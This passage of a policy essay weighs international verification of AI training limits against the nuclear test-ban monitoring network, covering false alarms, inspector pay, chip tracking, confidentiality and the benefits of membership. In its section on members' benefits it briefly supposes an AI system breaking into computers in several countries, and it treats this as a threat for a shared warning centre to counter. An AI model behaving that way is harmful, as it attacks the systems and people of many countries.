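False alarms deserve as much attention as missed violations. Suppose companies carry out 10,000 lawful training runs and ten forbidden ones in a year. A system that detects 90 percent of the forbidden runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones would raise 109 alarms, only nine of them real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would leave 19 alarms, which inspectors could realistically investigate. Seismologists had the same problem in 1958 with earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear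 tests.

The results would be useful even if one side later withdrew. But they would not show how someone who is really cheating behaves. A small cluster may also be much easier to monitor than a data centre with thousands of customers.

### The dispute over monitoring first

The CTBTO inherited both people and software from the earlier trials, which supports the claim that early monitoring builds skill and institutions. People who monitor AI would be harder to retain, because an organisation could train them for years and then lose them to the companies it monitors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

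It is harder to show that early seismic cooperation built trust between governments. It did not bring India or Pakistan into the treaty, or prevent the long arguments over inspections. It probably helped the scientists trust the instruments and one another, but their governments still had the same rivals and the same secrets to protect.

#### Weak checks that last

Critics of early monitoring fear that governments will adopt whatever they can measure now and keep it after it stops being useful. A limit on training computation is clearly at risk of this, because better training methods weaken it over time and a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computing to answer each question. Daley therefore considers it reasonable to monitor training computation for now but not permanently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting AI, which changes substantially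 every six to 24 months, with chemical weapons, where procedures from 1997 still largely work.

A single check can soon prove insufficient, as chip tracking shows. A location check would not stop a Chinese company from remotely renting a chip that has never left Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued rules on remote access in November 2026, before Congress had passed the location requirement.

Governments could respond by making the technical rules easy to change. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the head of the agency could change a computing limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but it might discourage states from joining, because governments are wary of accepting a limit that an international official can tighten immediately.

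The test ban provides little evidence for some critics' view that early monitoring would remove the reason to ratify anything stronger. Daley warns that opponents could present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. Joint trials might give them more material, but would also make exaggerated claims easier to refute if the organisers published error rates and let independent scientists repeat the tests.

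#### Too slow to matter

The commentary on the *Tentative Draft* advises against taking smaller steps first, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. The test-ban network lends this objection some support, since it took decades to prepare and is still unfinished. Even a chip-tracking law in a single country can take years to take effect. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its first requirements will be due around June 2027, more than two years after the bill was introduced.

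AI monitoring could spread faster than seismic stations, because some of it is software that runs on existing machines. Fleet Intelligence reached more than 100,000 chips within about a year of its announcement. Daley wants short cycles of testing for the same reason. But fast installation is not enough if the system detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, when it is too late to prevent anything.

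The objection is strongest against governments that use trials as an excuse to postpone a treaty. It is weaker against running trials during negotiations, because a treaty without tested monitoring might also take years to become useful. If the *Tentative Draft* is right about the danger, governments need to run trials and negotiate at the same time.

#### Trade secrets

Companies and governments also worry about what the monitors would learn. Even short, repeated confirmations that a company is complying might reveal how often it runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and electricity records, these confirmations might also reveal when the company expects to finish a model. A rival with better AI could later infer more from today's monitoring records.

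Proposals for monitoring AI usually rely on confidentiality to make monitoring acceptable. Krawec proposes that companies submit hardware inventories privately to a central body. Under the *Tentative Draft*, the agency would not share information about declared training runs unless it found a violation.

This would protect secrets, but it would give up one of the test-ban network's main strengths, which is that members can check the data themselves. Members of a confidential AI network would have to trust the agency's judgment, or at least the equipment and the people who tested it. Rivals might accept that if each had staff inside the agency, but those staff could then pass on what they saw.

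### What members would get

AI monitoring has no by-product as obviously useful as the test-ban network's earthquake data and tsunami warnings. Governments lose little by sharing recordings of earthquakes, which are not secret, but almost everything a monitor could learn about computing belongs to a company or government that may want to keep it private.

The benefit American legislators have in mind is access to chips. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and let partner countries receive "streamlined and larger shipments" of chips. This could attract countries that depend on imports, but it would do little for the United States, which already has the chips, or for China, which is trying to make its own. It would also give the supplier lasting leverage over the other members, who could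 lose their shipments in a dispute unrelated to AI safety.

Incident warnings would be closer to the tsunami service. If an AI system began breaking into computers in several countries, each government would want to know how the attack worked and how to stop it. A shared centre could collect reports, remove commercial details and send out alerts in time for others to protect themselves. Rivals would benefit too, since an attack on one country's software often works on another's. But a company might hesitate to report an embarrassing incident, as Russia did after Nyonoksa, so the centre might not receive the most important information.

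Smaller countries might also value a shared estimate of who has how much computing power. The United States and China can study each other's data centres with their own satellites and analysts, but most governments cannot. A centre that combined public records, satellite images and voluntary reports could give all its members the same figures and train their staff to question those figures. Data on electricity use would also help governments plan power grids.

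The United States and China, whose participation matters most, would gain least from such estimates. But shared data can help persuade other governments, which is one reason for the United States to pay for test-ban sensors even though it has better ones of its own. China might have a similar reason to support an AI network if it could use the data to answer accusations against its companies. That would require both countries to open at least some of their data centres to measurement.
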